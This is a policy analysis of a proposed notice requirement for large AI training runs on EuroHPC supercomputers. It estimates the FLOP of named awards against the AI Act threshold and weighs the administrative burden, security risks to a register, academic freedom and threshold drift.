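EuroHPC usually publishes awards in node-hours, which have to be converted to GPU-hours. EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* lists 2.2 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5 for a family of multilingual language models. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Breakthrough for generative AI research in Germany and Europe* gives the same award as 8.8 million GPU-hours, so each node has four GPUs. Von St. Vieth (2025) reports that JUPITER's nodes also have four.

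The table applies this conversion to the EuroLingua and EuroDistil awards and to three other awards described by EuroHPC JU. These are for a 70-billion-parameter model (*Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*), an engineering model (*Foundation models for unstructured physics simulations*), and a model trained on video and robot data (*EWM*). The last column gives the most computation the chips could deliver, assuming 100% utilisation and, on H100-class chips, 8-bit numbers.

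| Award | Machine | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Maximum FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLingua GPT | MareNostrum 5 | 8.8 million | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Basque language model | MareNostrum 5 | 518,000 | 7.4 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Physics model | JUPITER | 360,000 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| EuroDistil-Compact | MareNostrum 5 | 320,000 | 4.5 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| European World Models | Leonardo | 360,000 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²³ |

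Only EuroLingua would trigger a notice at 40% utilisation. Its grant, which began in May 2024, was large enough for a training run above the AI Act's threshold, but the project split its hours between several models and a study of data quality. If EuroHPC used the maximum instead, the level for a notice would fall to about 140,000 H100-hours, and the Basque, physics and EuroDistil projects would trigger notices too. The rule would have to specify which calculation applies, because wording such as "could pass 10²⁴ FLOP" allows either.

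Several other known awards would exceed the threshold at 40% utilisation, including OpenEuroLLM's grant, the EUROPA consortium's prize and Tilde's 2 million hours on LUMI. Tilde was one of four start-ups that shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI's *AI Grand Challenge winners*. An equal share would yield 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP on LUMI but 9 × 10²³ on Leonardo, so two winners with the same number of hours could fall on different sides of the threshold. Depending on how the other three winners' hours were divided, these awards would have led to four to seven notices since spring 2024, or two or three a year.

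The true number is probably higher, because EuroHPC's public list has only 475 entries, about a fifth of the 2,334 projects EuroHPC had supported by October 2025. However, very large AI projects are more likely than small ones to attract publicity.

Older statistics give an upper estimate of about 25 notices a year from Extreme Scale projects. EuroHPC JU made 75 Extreme Scale awards in roughly its first three years, with an average of 840,000 node-hours each. A project of that size would pass 10²⁴ FLOP on any of the large machines if it used nodes with four GPUs. The estimate assumes that every project used such nodes, which makes it too high because many run simulations on ordinary processors, but the newer AI routes would add a few notices. A single Large Scale application can request up to 4.6 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5, according to a copy of the call published by the funding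 directory Granted AI.

That leaves about three to thirty notices a year, compared with roughly 600 EuroHPC awards. If an official spent two working days on each notice, thirty would take 60 working days. The AI Office could probably absorb this, even with its small evaluation unit.

National time would add more. The German news service idw reports that about 15 million GPU-hours on JUPITER are available for training in connection with a video-generation project at the University of Bonn. If the project gets all of them, its training could use 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model responds to a person's body pose, so it might not count as general-purpose under the Commission's criteria, which refer to video generated from a text prompt. In that case, the AI Office would receive a notice about a very large run that the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not cover.

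### What would users lose?

Requiring a notice at 10²⁴ FLOP would not slow down start-ups on the Playground and Fast Lane routes, because their grants are too small to trigger one. This holds even under the stricter calculation, which puts the threshold at 140,000 H100-hours. For larger projects, EuroHPC could send the notice after approval and let work begin without waiting for a reply.

Ownership checks, however, would apply to every applicant. If each check took half an hour, 600 awards a year would require 300 hours, or about two months of one person's work. Checking rejected applications and national grants would take more time. Most companies could answer in minutes, but one with owners in several countries might wait for days.

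Interface's interviews suggest that start-ups could tolerate a modest delay. One wanted a decision "within two, three, four weeks at most", which is several times longer than EuroHPC promises on its fast routes. But half of the ten organisations interviewed named bureaucracy as a potential barrier. The sample is small, with only five start-ups, all in Poland, and the Polish AI factories had not yet opened, so interviewees were describing what they expected to need.

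They were at least as concerned about their data. Six of the ten raised the security of intellectual property, and one start-up attributed up to 95% of its value to data it had collected and labelled. A register of GPU-hours would not require anyone to hand over data or code, but a competitor could still learn from it when a company had begun a large project. Three respondents wanted strict isolation from other users that would withstand an outside security audit. One of the start-ups said it would trust a centre more if industry auditors could inspect it, "rather than the Ministry of Digitalisation". Such companies might accept the checks more readily if an independent auditor held the sensitive details and reported only whether a project had exceeded a threshold.

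A notice would reveal little new about many public projects. EuroHPC already publishes the Basque project's machine, hours, dates and purpose, for example. The risk is greater for companies whose awards remain confidential, and for gigafactory customers, who have not agreed to publish anything.

### A target for spies

A foreign intelligence service that broke into a complete register would learn which European organisations were training large models, where and when. It might also learn the names of owners and researchers. Today, an attacker has to collect this information from many centres. The stolen logins of 2020 showed that academic networks are not easy to protect.

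EuroHPC could reduce the damage by storing names separately from machine time and deleting details after a few years. National allocators could send the totals under coded identifiers, which only a small team could match to an organisation. But every country would have to use the same codes, or the register could not add up the machine time of a run split between countries. Whoever held the key to the codes would also become a target.

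The Council of the European Union lets the Governing Board make separate access rules for security-related use of the Union's computing time at a gigafactory. If the Board kept defence projects out of the register, their secrets would be safer, but overseers could miss a very large run. A separate, classified register would solve this problem at extra cost.

### Academic freedom

Researchers have reason to worry that a requirement to give notice could turn into a requirement to ask permission. The AI Act excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and a university might object if the AI Office questioned such a project because of its size. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects academic freedom.

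A notice that records a large grant interferes little with research, but a power to suspend the work interferes much more, especially if an official could use it against research that embarrassed a government or a powerful company. User checks can also do harm if centres treat a researcher's nationality as a warning sign. The rules could limit these risks by stating that a notice creates no new duty for a research project, requiring written reasons for any suspension, and basing checks on the user's employer and the source of funds.

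### A threshold that loses its meaning

The notice level would need frequent revision. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rises sixfold each year. To keep pace, the level would have to fall from 700,000 H100-hours to about 20,000 within two years.

That is below the limit for a Fast Lane grant. The notice would then affect the small companies it was meant to spare, and the number of cases would grow from a few dozen to perhaps hundreds.

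*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel should regularly adjust compute thresholds, using broad tests of what models can do. If a new model matched an older one with much less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. For EuroHPC, the panel could also exempt types of projects that had never raised concern, such as weather models, so that a lower threshold would not cover every large scientific project.

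### Are the rules worth their burden?

There is a serious case for doing nothing. The leading AI companies have far more compute than EuroHPC, and a developer with harmful intent could rent chips from a commercial cloud provider that makes fewer checks. None of the start-ups that Interface interviewed described its main work as building large language models. A scheme could therefore impose paperwork on hundreds of medical and space projects without finding a dangerous one.

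This objection is strongest against the heavy measures. A suspension power across all sites would require new law, round-the-clock staff and an appeals process, and the event it guards against may never happen on a public machine. EuroHPC could write much of the same protection into its terms of use, and wait until the gigafactories open to seek a wider power.

This argument is weaker against the two extra questions and the notice. EuroHPC already collects most of the information, there would probably be few notices, and at least one past grant was large enough for a training run above the AI Act's threshold. An ownership question would also help centres comply with sanctions law and the American chip rule, whatever its value for AI safety.

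The Board could test the notice on Union grants for two years and publish how many notices it sent, how long they took and how often the AI Office had already heard from the developer. If the AI Office already knew about every project in the notices, the Board would have good grounds to end the rule.
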